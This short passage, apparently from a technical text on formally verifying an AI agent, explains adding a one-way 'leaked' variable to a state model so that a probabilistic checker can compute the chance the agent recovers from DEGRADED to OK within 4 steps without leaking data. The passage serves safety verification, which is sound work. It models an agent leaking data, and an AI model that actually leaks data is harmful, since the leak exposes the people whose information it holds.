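The model also has to record the harm. If a leak moves the agent to DEGRADED and the agent then returns to OK, the checker can't distinguish that OK from any other. An extra variable that switches to "leaked" and never switches back solves this, but it doubles the number of states. The checker can then compute the probability that the agent returns to OK within 4 steps without leaking anything on the way.
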